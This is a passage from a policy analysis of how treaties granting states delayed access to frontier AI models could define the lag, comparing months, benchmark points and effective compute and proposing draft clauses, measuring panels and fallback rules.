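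Suppose the reference model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has a true multiplier of 4, while the offered model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has a true multiplier of 2. Their effective compute is 2 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁶, so the offered model is 20-fold behind and breaches a tenfold limit. The supplier has three ways to reach exactly tenfold:

- It reports a multiplier of 2 for the reference model, for example by leaving out an unpublished method.
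- It reports a multiplier of 4 for the offered model, for example by multiplying gains that overlap.
- It reports about 2.8 for both and argues that the two models used equally good methods.

The third is the hardest to expose because each figure is off by a factor of only 1.4, and honest estimates of the yearly rate differ by far more than that.

The parties could infer the multiplier from benchmark scores instead of relying on the supplier for it, but training compute would then cancel out of the calculation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that researchers usually calculate the quality of the methods as a residual, A = C/T, where C is an index of capability and T is training compute. Multiplying A by T to get effective compute gives C again.

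Suppose benchmark scores show that the offered model performs like a model trained with baseline methods using 10²⁶ FLOP. The multiplier is 2 if the supplier reports that training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 10 if it reports 10²⁵ FLOP, but the effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP either way. The clause is therefore a limit on benchmark scores expressed in FLOP, and the supplier can influence the result by training the offered model on the tests or testing the reference model carelessly. The parties would do better to set the limit in benchmark scores, without converting them to FLOP.

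### What an auditor would need to see

Effective compute adds information only if an auditor can measure the methods separately from the final scores. For that, the supplier would have to disclose at least the following, in addition to its compute records:

- the training code and settings for both models, including any change made partway through a run
- the sources and mix of the training data, and which models wrote any synthetic part of it
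- the supplier's own experiments comparing old and new methods at several sizes, including the failed ones
- snapshots of both models from different stages of training
- the methods and compute used after pre-training

With the code and data, the auditor could train small models with the old and the new method. Patel and Han's design is a useful template because they used five compute budgets, repeated most runs and tuned the learning rate, a setting that strongly affects the result. They also show why the auditor has to choose the test in advance, since the loss on either method's own data is not a fair comparison when the two methods come with different data.

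Small runs will miss gains that appear only at scale. A budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP is one fifty-millionth of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To test at a hundredth of that run's scale, the auditor would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each run, almost as much as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Few recipients would pay for that, and the supplier would benefit from a cheap audit that understated the gains from its newest methods.

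The auditor can use the snapshots for a full-scale check that takes less compute. The auditor tests them on text that neither model has seen and finds the point at which the reference model first matched the finished offered model. If the offered model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the reference model reached the same loss after 10²⁵, the newer method was at least five times as efficient at that level. The true figure is probably higher, because a very large model partway through its training has used more compute than necessary to reach a modest loss. This check covers only pre-training, so the auditor would still have to use task scores to estimate gains made after it.

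*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers a partial precedent for inspecting methods. It would have inspectors verify that permitted training runs use only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Their job would be simpler than auditing effective compute, because finding one unapproved method would be enough to show a violation. An auditor would also have to work out how much each method added to effective compute.

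Suppliers have good reasons to refuse this kind of disclosure. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival that learned a year's worth of them could do as much as if it had three times the compute. The recipient could also become a rival if it broke its promise not to build frontier models. Even an auditor who leaks nothing on purpose will remember which methods worked, and may later work for a competitor.

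Anthropic's current policy allows it to remove details of its models and training methods from public risk reports. Outside reviewers can receive almost complete versions, but they may not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Confidential review is therefore possible in principle, but Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and they assess risk rather than efficiency. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as still relying largely on self-reporting.

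The multiplier itself can be sensitive. If an auditor reported that a company's methods had improved tenfold in a year, and outsiders had assumed threefold, rivals would learn that a large gain was possible and might look for it. Reporting only whether the offered model met the limit would protect the supplier's secrets, but the recipient would have to accept a result based on a number it could not see and an estimate that experts could reasonably dispute.

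## Testing each definition against faster, slower and halted progress

The parties fix the size of a lag when they sign, but the pace of AI progress can change during the agreement. In a simple model where the frontier rises steadily by g points a year on the ECI, a lag of L months equals a gap of g × L / 12 points, and a gap of G points equals a lag of 12 × G / g months.

The recent pace of 14 points a year began with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models have improved by only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag equals a seven-point gap. If the pace doubles to 28, a six-month lag equals 14 points and a seven-point gap equals a lag of only 3 months. If the pace falls to 6, a six-month lag equals 3 points and a seven-point gap equals a lag of 14 months.

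### Four clauses in six scenarios

To include the compute definitions in the model, we assume that ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms). Each tenfold increase in effective compute then adds about 12 points.

On these assumptions, a model six months behind the frontier has 45 per cent of the reference model's training compute and 26 per cent of its effective compute. The four clauses in the table therefore start out equivalent and differ only when the pace of progress changes.

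| Scenario | Points a year | Six-month clause | Seven-point clause | At least 45% of training compute | At least 26% of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 14 | 6 months, 7 points | 6 months, 7 points | 6 months, 7 points | 6 months, 7 points |
| Pace doubles through algorithms alone | 28 | 6 months, 14 points | 3 months, 7 points | 6 months, 14 points | 3 months, 7 points |
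| Pace doubles through compute and algorithms equally | 28 | 6 months, 14 points | 3 months, 7 points | 3 months, 7 points | 3 months, 7 points |
| Compute and algorithms both slow down | 6 | 6 months, 3 points | 14 months, 7 points | 14 months, 7 points | 14 months, 7 points |
| Compute stops growing, algorithms continue | 5.7 | 6 months, 2.8 points | 15 months, 7 points | no limit | 15 months, 7 points |
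| All progress halts | 0 | no gap after 6 months | 7 points permanently | 7 points permanently | 7 points permanently |

Under the six-month clause, the recipient loses if progress speeds up and the supplier loses if it slows down. The seven-point clause reverses this. A clause that measures the lag in months on the index behaves like the six-month clause in this model, because the frontier rises smoothly and the offered AI system was once at the frontier.

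The effect of the training-compute clause depends on what causes the change in pace. If algorithms alone double the pace, training runs keep growing fivefold a year, so the offered model is still six months old but twice as many points behind. That would require the yearly gain from algorithms to rise from threefold to 45-fold, about three and a half times as fast on a logarithmic scale. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, under somewhat different assumptions, that algorithmic progress would have to be two and a half to three times as fast.

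The training-compute clause fails altogether if training runs stop growing, for example because of a treaty or a chip shortage, while methods keep improving. The supplier could offer the same model indefinitely, since it would always have at least 45 per cent of the newest model's training compute. The recipient would fall 5.7 points further behind every year without the supplier breaching the agreement.

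The effective-compute clause gives the same results as the seven-point clause in every scenario, but only because the model assumes that points follow effective compute exactly. In practice, an evaluator would have to detect a change in algorithmic progress before the effective-compute clause could reflect it.

For the recipient to catch up fully under the six-month clause, a halt must stop development as well as releases. If companies keep developing models internally without releasing them, the recipient catches up only with the best released model.

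The pace of progress also determines how long a named benchmark remains useful. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a limit of ten percentage points requires the offered model to score 40 per cent when the reference model scores 50. That is a gap of about two ECI points, or seven weeks of progress at 14 ECI points a year. Once the reference model scores 99 per cent, the offered model may score 89, about 12 ECI points lower, or ten months behind at the same pace. The frontier takes about 19 months to go from 50 to 99 per cent at 14 points a year, nine months at 28 and almost four years at 6.

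### The clauses applied to past records

The pace of progress has varied enough since 2023 to test a six-month clause and a seven-point clause on real models. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores and includes models from every company. Under the six-month clause, the recipient gets the best model released at least six months earlier. Under the seven-point clause, the supplier offers the oldest model that complies.

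| Date | Best model (ECI) | Gap under the six-month clause | Age of the model under the seven-point clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 0.3 points | 11.6 months |
| 31 December 2024 | o1 (142.7) | 12.7 points | 3.6 months |
| 31 July 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | 4.8 points | 7.4 months |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 7.4 points | 4.8 months |

The scores have intervals several points wide, so small differences in the table mean little. But the same six-month clause would have left the recipient level with the frontier in early 2024 and far behind it at the end of that year.

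Negotiators would have had trouble predicting this. Between the launches of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the frontier rose by less than four points, or about three points a year. Negotiators who converted six months into points at that rate would have set a limit of 1.5 points. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, no older model was within 1.5 points of it, so the supplier would have had to offer o1 itself on launch day.

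The date of the change was also hard to establish afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up on the ECI to April 2024 and the speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. An agreement that adjusts its limit when the pace changes would therefore need to specify which data establish the change and when the new limit takes effect.

### A sudden jump

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a gain of that size would normally take more than four months.

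Under a seven-point clause, the minimum score for the offered model would have risen from 162 to 167 overnight. A supplier offering Fable 5, at 162.5, would have had to replace it with something like GPT-6 Astra, which was about two months old. If the frontier then continued to rise at 14 points a year, the minimum would pass 169 around the end of December. After that, the supplier would have to offer Fable 5.2 itself, unless it had a model with a score in between.

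A recipient with a six-month clause would have had GPT-5.5 Pro on 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The recipient's gap would have widened from 7.3 points to 12.3. It would have received Fable 5 on 9 December, which would have narrowed the gap by less than a point. It would get GPT-6 Astra in March 2027 and Fable 5.2 in May. These gaps combine scores from two versions of the index, so they could be off by a point or two.

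If a new model's score jumped by more than the agreed number of points, the supplier would have no older model that complies. This nearly happened in September 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points higher than any earlier model. The supplier could still avoid handing over its best model by offering a smaller one from the same generation. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna came out on the same day as GPT-5.6 Sol and scores 4.9 points lower.

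A jump may also be temporary. If a company gets ahead by spending much more than usual on one model, and its spending then returns to trend, the frontier could stay almost flat for the next few months. The gap under a six-month clause would shrink without any action by the parties. Under a seven-point clause, the recipient would already have gained early access to a better model.

### Is progress speeding up?

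The best evidence of a recent change comes from Anthropic's internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers "well-specified tasks", whose results a program or a language model can grade.

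Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or it may tune its models less for benchmarks than its rivals do. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

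If the public frontier accelerated from 14 points a year by the same factors, a six-month lag would equal 9 to 21 points, and a seven-point gap would last two to four and a half months.

The public scores do not clearly show such a change. Epoch AI describes the trend since September 2024 as linear. In its September table, records rose by 12.8 points a year up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and by 18.2 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026, a speed-up of about 40 per cent. But if the period is split at GPT-5, released two months before GPT-5 Pro, the two rates are almost identical. The record of 174 suggests an even faster pace of about 28 points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, though this period ends with a jump and mixes two versions of the index.

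Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is unmistakable only when the data include unreleased models. If he is right, a lag term that counts only released models would understate the recipient's disadvantage. The supplier's staff could be using unreleased models whose lead over the recipient's model grows each month, while the gap between the recipient's model and the best released one stays within the agreed limit.

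*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. This corresponds to the scenario in which algorithms alone double the pace. In that scenario, a training-compute clause leaves the recipient 14 points behind instead of seven.

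A recipient could not verify METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public benchmark results are also becoming less useful because Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

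Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI had automated some components of the research with people still involved. A month later, however, the company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he also linked it to a faster launch schedule.

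These statements are compatible if AI saves researchers time on some steps while others still limit the overall pace. A company can also launch models more often without gaining more points a year. Under a six-month clause, more frequent launches would give the recipient smaller and more regular improvements but not change its average distance from the frontier.

The two companies may also be progressing at different speeds. A lag measured from Anthropic's best model could then grow in points while one measured from Google's stayed the same. The parties should therefore estimate the pace for the reference model they have chosen, not for the whole industry.

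### If the acceleration compounds or ends

Cotra is mainly concerned that faster progress could produce AI that speeds up research even more. Suppose the pace starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year. After two years, a six-month lag would equal 24 points, and a seven-point gap would last less than seven weeks. After three years, the lag would equal 47 points and the gap would last just over three weeks. A supplier might then not have time to test and prepare each model it offers to comply with the seven-point clause.

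Cotra calls the estimates behind this concern very uncertain. In her simple model, researchers must at first work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times as fast by now. The required speedup keeps growing because new ideas get harder to find, so the acceleration could also level off.

Experiments by Epoch AI suggest that AI cannot yet do this research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. This early version of the test covers only one technique, and AI can speed up researchers a great deal without replacing them.

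More money could also speed up progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annualized rate, eightfold in 2026. If companies spend the extra revenue on larger training runs, a training-compute clause will reflect the resulting speed-up.

A slowdown is also possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several curves on data they had not been fitted to. Three of its four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which reasoning models seem to have driven. If the acceleration came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, it could end when companies can no longer expand that training as quickly. *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which the time horizon's doubling time, three and a half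 months in 2024 and 2025, returns to its earlier seven months by 2027.

Under that scenario, a six-month lag would shrink from a 3.3-fold difference in time horizon to a 1.8-fold difference. A clause that lets the offered model's horizon be a third as long as the reference model's would allow a lag of 11 months instead of five and a half. The results from November 2026 show no such slowdown yet, but a five-year agreement has to allow for one.

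### What a lag costs the recipient

The model shows how each lag changes, but not which unit best matches the recipient's loss. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* offers evidence from buyers who can choose between old and new models.

The study covers 358 model versions sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of code. For each week from February 2024 to October 2026, it multiplied the tokens each version processed by their list price, then calculated the version's share of all paid revenue. It followed each share from the fourth week after launch, when most early users had set the model up. It counted a version as frontier if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of the versions on offer.

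The median frontier version lost half of its share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. After a year, it had about 4 per cent of its early share left. The models had not changed, and their prices rarely changed. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and most of the rest went to newer versions from the same company.

The study explains the speed of the decline with a simple relationship:

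yearly decline in log share = sensitivity of demand to capability × yearly growth of rivals' capability

The study estimated the sensitivity by comparing the shares of stronger and weaker models at the same time. Other things being equal, a model whose capability is one standard deviation higher has about 15 times the share. On average, the formula matched the observed rates of decline across twelve kinds of use, including in data that the study had not used to estimate the sensitivity.

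According to this formula, a given gap in capability costs a model the same proportion of its share at any pace, while a given number of months costs more when progress is faster. The study's estimate for frontier versions is a decline of about 7 per cent a week. If that rate rises and falls with the pace of the ECI, the offered model would keep the following proportion of its early share:

| Points a year | Six-month clause | Seven-point clause |
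|---|---|---|
| 6 | 46% | 16% |
| 14 | 16% | 16% |
| 28 | 3% | 16% |

A recipient whose companies compete with users of the newest models should therefore prefer a limit in points. Under a limit in months, it would lose the most when progress was fastest, which is also when it would most regret having given up its own frontier development.

This conclusion assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which nobody has established. Moving from 165 to 172 might let a model run a laboratory unaided, while moving from 158 to 165 might only make it better at tasks it could already do.

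Market share is also an imperfect measure of loss. Software developers may switch for a small improvement because switching is very easy for them, so a large fall in share doesn't prove that the old model became much less useful. OpenRouter's data leave out large organisations with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model within their own systems. A government ministry is more like these organisations than like a developer on OpenRouter.

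The total revenue of older models suggests a smaller loss. The market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than before, despite its much smaller share. Many users evidently still found a year-old model worth paying for.

### When a threshold matters more than distance

A recipient may care less about its distance from the frontier than about whether its model can do a particular job. The marketplace data show that how much a lag matters depends on the use. In programming, a frontier version loses half of its share in nine weeks. In role-play, this takes seven months, and in translation its share doesn't decline, probably because translations from these models are already good enough for most buyers, so they have little reason to switch to a better model.

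If a job requires a model with a certain benchmark score, a lag makes the recipient wait after the frontier reaches that score. A six-month clause limits this wait to six months at any pace of progress. Under a seven-point clause, the recipient has no right to such a model until the frontier is seven points above the required score, which takes three months if the frontier gains 28 points a year and 14 months if it gains 6.

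GPT-4, for example, was released in March 2023 and scores 126.2. Under a six-month clause, the recipient would have had it in September 2023. Under a seven-point clause, the supplier would not have owed the recipient a model of that quality until the frontier passed 133.2. That happened with o1-mini in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's launch.

The threshold argument therefore supports defining the lag in months, while the evidence from programming supports defining it in benchmark points. Which argument matters more depends on whether the recipient has to keep up with someone else. A health service that wants to translate patient letters can ignore newer models once its own is accurate enough. But if a bank trades against users of newer models, the capability it needs rises as its competitors' models improve.

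In cyber defence, both the length of the delay and the capability gap matter. Once attackers have a model that can break into a company network, defenders need one that can find the same weaknesses first, so every month of delay leaves them exposed. But if the attackers' models keep improving, defenders who get such a model can still fall behind.

Thresholds are also less sharp than the argument implies. Kimi K3 occasionally completed the simulated attack on a company network, and even the most reliable US models sometimes failed, so there is no obvious point at which a model becomes able to carry out such an attack. The success rate needed also depends on the use, since an attacker may be satisfied with one success in ten while a defender may need to find nearly every weakness.

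For a recipient that needs a model above a certain capability threshold, it also matters when progress might stop. If the frontier halts four points above the threshold, a six-month clause gives the recipient a suitable model within six months, while a seven-point clause may never provide one.

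## Writing a clause that combines several measures

A limit in months gives the recipient a date it can plan around, and a limit in benchmark points stops it from falling far behind when progress speeds up. One clause can contain both, but the drafter then has to decide whether the supplier must open access when either condition is met or only when both are.

### The earlier or the later of two dates

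Suppose the clause gives each model two dates, one six months after its release and the other when a newer model scores seven points higher on the ECI. If ECI scores rise by 14 points a year, the two dates coincide. The table shows when access opens at other rates of increase, in months after release.

| Points a year | Seven-point date | Earlier of the two | Later of the two | Earlier, with a three-month minimum | Later, with a nine-month maximum |
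|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 28 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 | never | 6 | never | 6 | 9 |

"The earlier of" favours the recipient. If progress is steady, each model is at most six months old and at most seven points behind when access opens. "The later of" favours the supplier, which keeps a lead of at least six months and at least seven points. A supplier that accepts "the earlier of" can ask for larger numbers in return, such as eight months and ten points. Access would then open after 4.3 months if progress is 28 points a year, and after eight months if it is 14 or 6 points a year.

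A minimum delay changes the result only under the earlier-of rule, where it gives the supplier time to test and prepare a model before handing it over. A maximum delay changes the result only under the later-of rule, where the recipient could otherwise wait forever if the frontier stopped advancing.

The minimum would already have mattered in November 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it scored 166 on the ECI, level with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with 174 points, which put both models eight points behind. Under the earlier-of rule, the recipient would have gained access to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after its launch, and Google would have had to give access to Argon because of a competitor's release. A three-month minimum would have delayed access to Fable 5.1 until 1 December. Under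 the later-of rule, the recipient would wait until 1 March 2027.

### A draft in six steps

The following draft uses the earlier date with a three-month minimum. A supplier with more bargaining power would replace steps 2 and 3 with the later date and a maximum.

1. Reference model: "The reference model is the highest-scoring model that any company in the supplier's jurisdiction has released. A company releases a model when an outside organisation first uses it for its own work, or 60 days after most of the company's staff can use it, whichever comes first."
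2. Main measure: "The supplier shall open each released model to the recipient when the reference model scores seven points higher on the index, but need not do so within three months of the model's release."
3. Backstop: "The supplier shall in any case open the model six months after its release."
4. Measuring body: "A panel shall measure the scores. The supplier's institute and the recipient's institute shall each appoint one member, and the two members shall choose a chair."
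5. Timetable: "The supplier shall report each release within five days and give the panel access within ten more. The panel shall publish its scores within 30 days of the release. If they show that access is due, the supplier shall open it within 14 days."
6. Remedy: "For each day that the supplier is late, the recipient shall receive the next model two days sooner. If the supplier is more than 60 days late, the recipient may suspend its own obligations."

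The reference model comes from the supplier's jurisdiction because the supplier can order its own companies to cooperate with testers, but not foreign ones. If a foreign company built the world's best model, the recipient could fall more than seven points behind it without any breach.

The timetable reduces the recipient's gain from the points rule. After the launch of Fable 5.2, the panel would have had until 9 December to publish its scores, and the supplier until 23 December to open Fable 5.1. The recipient would still have received it almost ten weeks sooner than under a plain six-month clause. The backstop doesn't depend on the panel, so a slow test would not delay it.

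The remedy starts small because the recipient's largest threat, to resume its own frontier development, is weak for most states. A supplier that knows this would not worry much about being a few weeks late. Under the draft, if the supplier delivered one model 20 days late, the next would be due 40 days earlier, so the supplier would gain no time overall.

### Beating a free download

A recipient should compare the agreed lag with the lag it would face without an agreement. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, a guaranteed lag of eight months gives the recipient little that it couldn't already download.

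The measured lag can change quickly when a new model is released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it on an Artificial Analysis index designed to compare models over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level on that index with Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. Under a plain six-month clause, the recipient would not get Fable 5.1 until March 2027, almost four months after anyone could download a model with a similar score.

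The result depends on which open-weight models the recipient is willing to use. The best US model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and matched Fable 5, which was then 175 days old. A recipient that refuses to run Chinese models would therefore have had to wait only eight more days for Fable 5 under the six-month clause. Both comparisons use a single index, and open-weight models have trailed by longer on some other indices.

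A clause can turn this comparison into a minimum standard:

"If an open-weight model scores higher than every model available to the recipient, the supplier shall within 30 days give the recipient access to a model that scores higher than the open-weight model, or to its best released model if none scores higher. This duty applies even within three months of a model's release."

The supplier gives up little by accepting this floor, because it can't keep a capability scarce by withholding it from one customer when everyone else can download it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), explains why such controls weaken over time. Each actor weighs a capability's value to them against the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

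For example, suppose three groups value a capability at $1 billion, $300 million and $50 million, and reproducing it costs $500 million. Only the first group has a reason to pay. If the cost falls threefold a year, it drops to $167 million after one year, and the second group has a reason to pay too. After three years it is below $19 million, and all three do. The number of actors a government must watch grows even though its policy hasn't changed. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools buy time but may not contain a capability permanently, and that governments should use this time to build safeguards and defences.

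Falling costs affect both the untrustworthy actors in Sytsma's framework and access agreements, which are usually between partners. A fixed lag protects less each year if followers can copy new models sooner. The floor adjusts for this, so the parties don't have to renegotiate the lag whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

Suppliers could still object that the open-weight model was tuned for public tests or scored well by chance the first time. The panel should therefore compare the models on private tests and repeat the comparison before the floor takes effect.

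A supplier may also resent having to open a better model to the recipient because a rival copied an older one, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing with Kimi K3. But the recipient did not do the copying, and if the clause excluded rival models accused of copying, the supplier would have a reason to accuse every strong one.

### What a general score leaves out

The value of access at a six-month lag also depends on the field. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber, and by about seven months on Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test of visual and spatial reasoning. The free alternative is weaker in these fields, so access at a six-month lag is worth more to the recipient.

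A floor matters most in cyber, because attackers can use the same free models. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A state that defends its networks with a model weaker than GLM-5.3 is worse off than if it had signed nothing and downloaded GLM-5.3. The recipient should therefore be able to name one or two fields in which the floor applies separately.

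Price can also outweigh a difference in scores. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. A ministry that processes millions of simple documents might reasonably prefer the freely available model even if the one offered under the agreement scores higher.

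Open weights also let the recipient run the model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to particular tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. But a closed model lets its developer watch for misuse and improve the safeguards after release, which nobody can enforce on downloaded copies.

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks of importing a model: the supplier may raise prices or withhold the full version, restrict the supply, or cut off access. A lag term covers none of them. Restricted supply is the most likely to cause trouble even when the supplier acts in good faith. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026 cites an estimate that the world's capacity to run models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. States can't stockpile this capacity as they stockpile oil. An agreement should therefore guarantee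 a volume of use and a maximum price along with the model.

Leicht doesn't consider open-weight models a reliable substitute either, because their developers may stop publishing them once other countries depend on them. A recipient can accept a slightly longer lag than that of the best free model in exchange for secure hosting, support and a guaranteed volume, but it should then count the extra months as a concession.

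### Who measures, and with what access

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suggests that two national institutes can meet a 30-day deadline. UK AISI and CAISI published it within 11 days of the model's launch, before its weights were due. It was preliminary and covered only cyber capabilities, so a full set of tests would take longer. The testing need not be expensive. One attempt by Opus 4.6 at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85, so AISI's usual ten attempts would cost about $850.

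The panel needs access to the reference model and to every model that might be due, in the version and with the settings that customers can buy. The supplier's duty to provide this access has to be separate from its duty to the recipient. Otherwise, the supplier could delay the date a model is due by withholding the newer model from the panel. If it withholds one, the panel can use the highest score that the developer has published.

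The parties should agree on the candidate tests before anyone knows the scores. An outside review helps because many published benchmarks have faults. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI had recently examined eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. If one in eight is typical, a panel that needs ten good tests may have to start with about 80 candidates.

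The agreement also has to specify the software in which the models are tested. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, criticises both CAISI and the ECI for using simple standard setups. Developers train their models to work inside products such as Claude Code, so a standard setup may measure a gap that customers never experience. The panel could run both models in the standard setup and in each developer's own product, and use the result from whichever setup the parties named in advance.

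The clause also needs a rule for measurement error. Suppose the panel measures a gap of 7.5 points, with an interval from 5.5 to 9.5. If access opened only when the whole interval was above seven, the recipient would have to wait until the measured gap was nine. At 14 points a year, that would take about six more weeks. A fairer rule uses the central estimate and lets either party pay for one repeat test within 30 days. The repeat test also protects the supplier, because a reference model's new record score may be due to luck.

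### What vagueness costs

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan shows what can go wrong without such rules. In its proposed deal, the United States and China make their AI computing visible to each other, and each can destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own by doing so. The plan describes monitoring and deterrence in detail but has no procedure for governments to decide what the deal allows. In one dispute in the scenario, the outcome depends on what most countries consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

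Critics of the plan argue that governments would hesitate to sign it without knowing how disputes would be settled short of economic ruin. Those who proposed it reply that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and that they would welcome a better design.

A promise of "near-frontier access" has the same defect on a smaller scale. If the supplier decides a nine-month-old model is near enough, the recipient can either accept it or break the agreement. Neither side knows in advance which delays the other will tolerate, so a small disagreement can threaten the whole arrangement.

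Critics of the plan also compare it with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because radar can detect a launch. Deterrence would be much weaker if the only warning came from a panel of experts who often disagreed. In a lag term, a missed date is similarly easy to detect, whereas experts may disagree about a score gap. This is a good reason to keep the six-month backstop even if both parties prefer to measure the lag in points.

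Disputes about facts should go to the panel, which can decide within 14 days whether a model scored seven points higher. Disputes about the meaning of the agreement, such as whether a model with new safeguards is a new release, should go to arbitrators. Until the arbitrators rule, the supplier should follow the panel's finding. The supplier would then risk giving access too early, and it couldn't undo what the recipient had already done with the model. But if access stayed closed during every dispute, the supplier could extend the lag by starting one.

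### Rules for a measure that fails

Lenders have already dealt with a measure that stopped working. Banks had tied the interest on many loans to LIBOR, a benchmark rate based on what banks charge one another. Most contracts did not provide for its permanent end. The ARRC, a committee that the US Federal Reserve convened to plan the move away from LIBOR, published template wording for new loans (ARRC, 2020).

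ARRC's *LIBOR Fallback Language Summary* describes three parts of fallback language: an event that triggers the change, a replacement rate or a ranked list of them, and an adjustment for the difference between the old rate and the new one. A lag term needs equivalents of all three, and a rule for the period between the trigger and the replacement taking effect.

| Question | ARRC's loan wording | Equivalent in a lag term |
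|---|---|---|
| What triggers the change? | The rate ends, or its regulator announces that it is no longer representative | The publisher stops updating the index, or the panel finds it saturated |
| What if only part of it fails? | The lender's agent removes the missing interest period and can restore it later | The panel suspends the field without usable tests and can restore it later |
| What replaces it? | The first available rate on a ranked list | The first available index on a ranked list |
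| What keeps the deal fair? | An adjustment added to the new rate | A conversion factor for the seven-point limit |
| What applies meanwhile? | Another rate named in the contract | The six-month backstop |
| Who decides? | The lender's agent, whose decision is binding unless clearly mistaken | The panel, on the same terms |

ARRC had earlier offered lenders the simpler option of agreeing on a replacement when the time came. It dropped this option in 2020, partly because amending thousands of loans at once might be impossible, and partly because whichever side was stronger at the time could exploit the negotiation. A borrower could refuse a fair adjustment, or lenders could block a new rate and leave the borrower paying a higher one. An access agreement that leaves the replacement index to later negotiation has the same weakness. If the index fails when progress is fast, the supplier gains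 from every month without a replacement and has no reason to agree on one.

**When a test is saturated.** "Near the maximum" is too vague for a trigger. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

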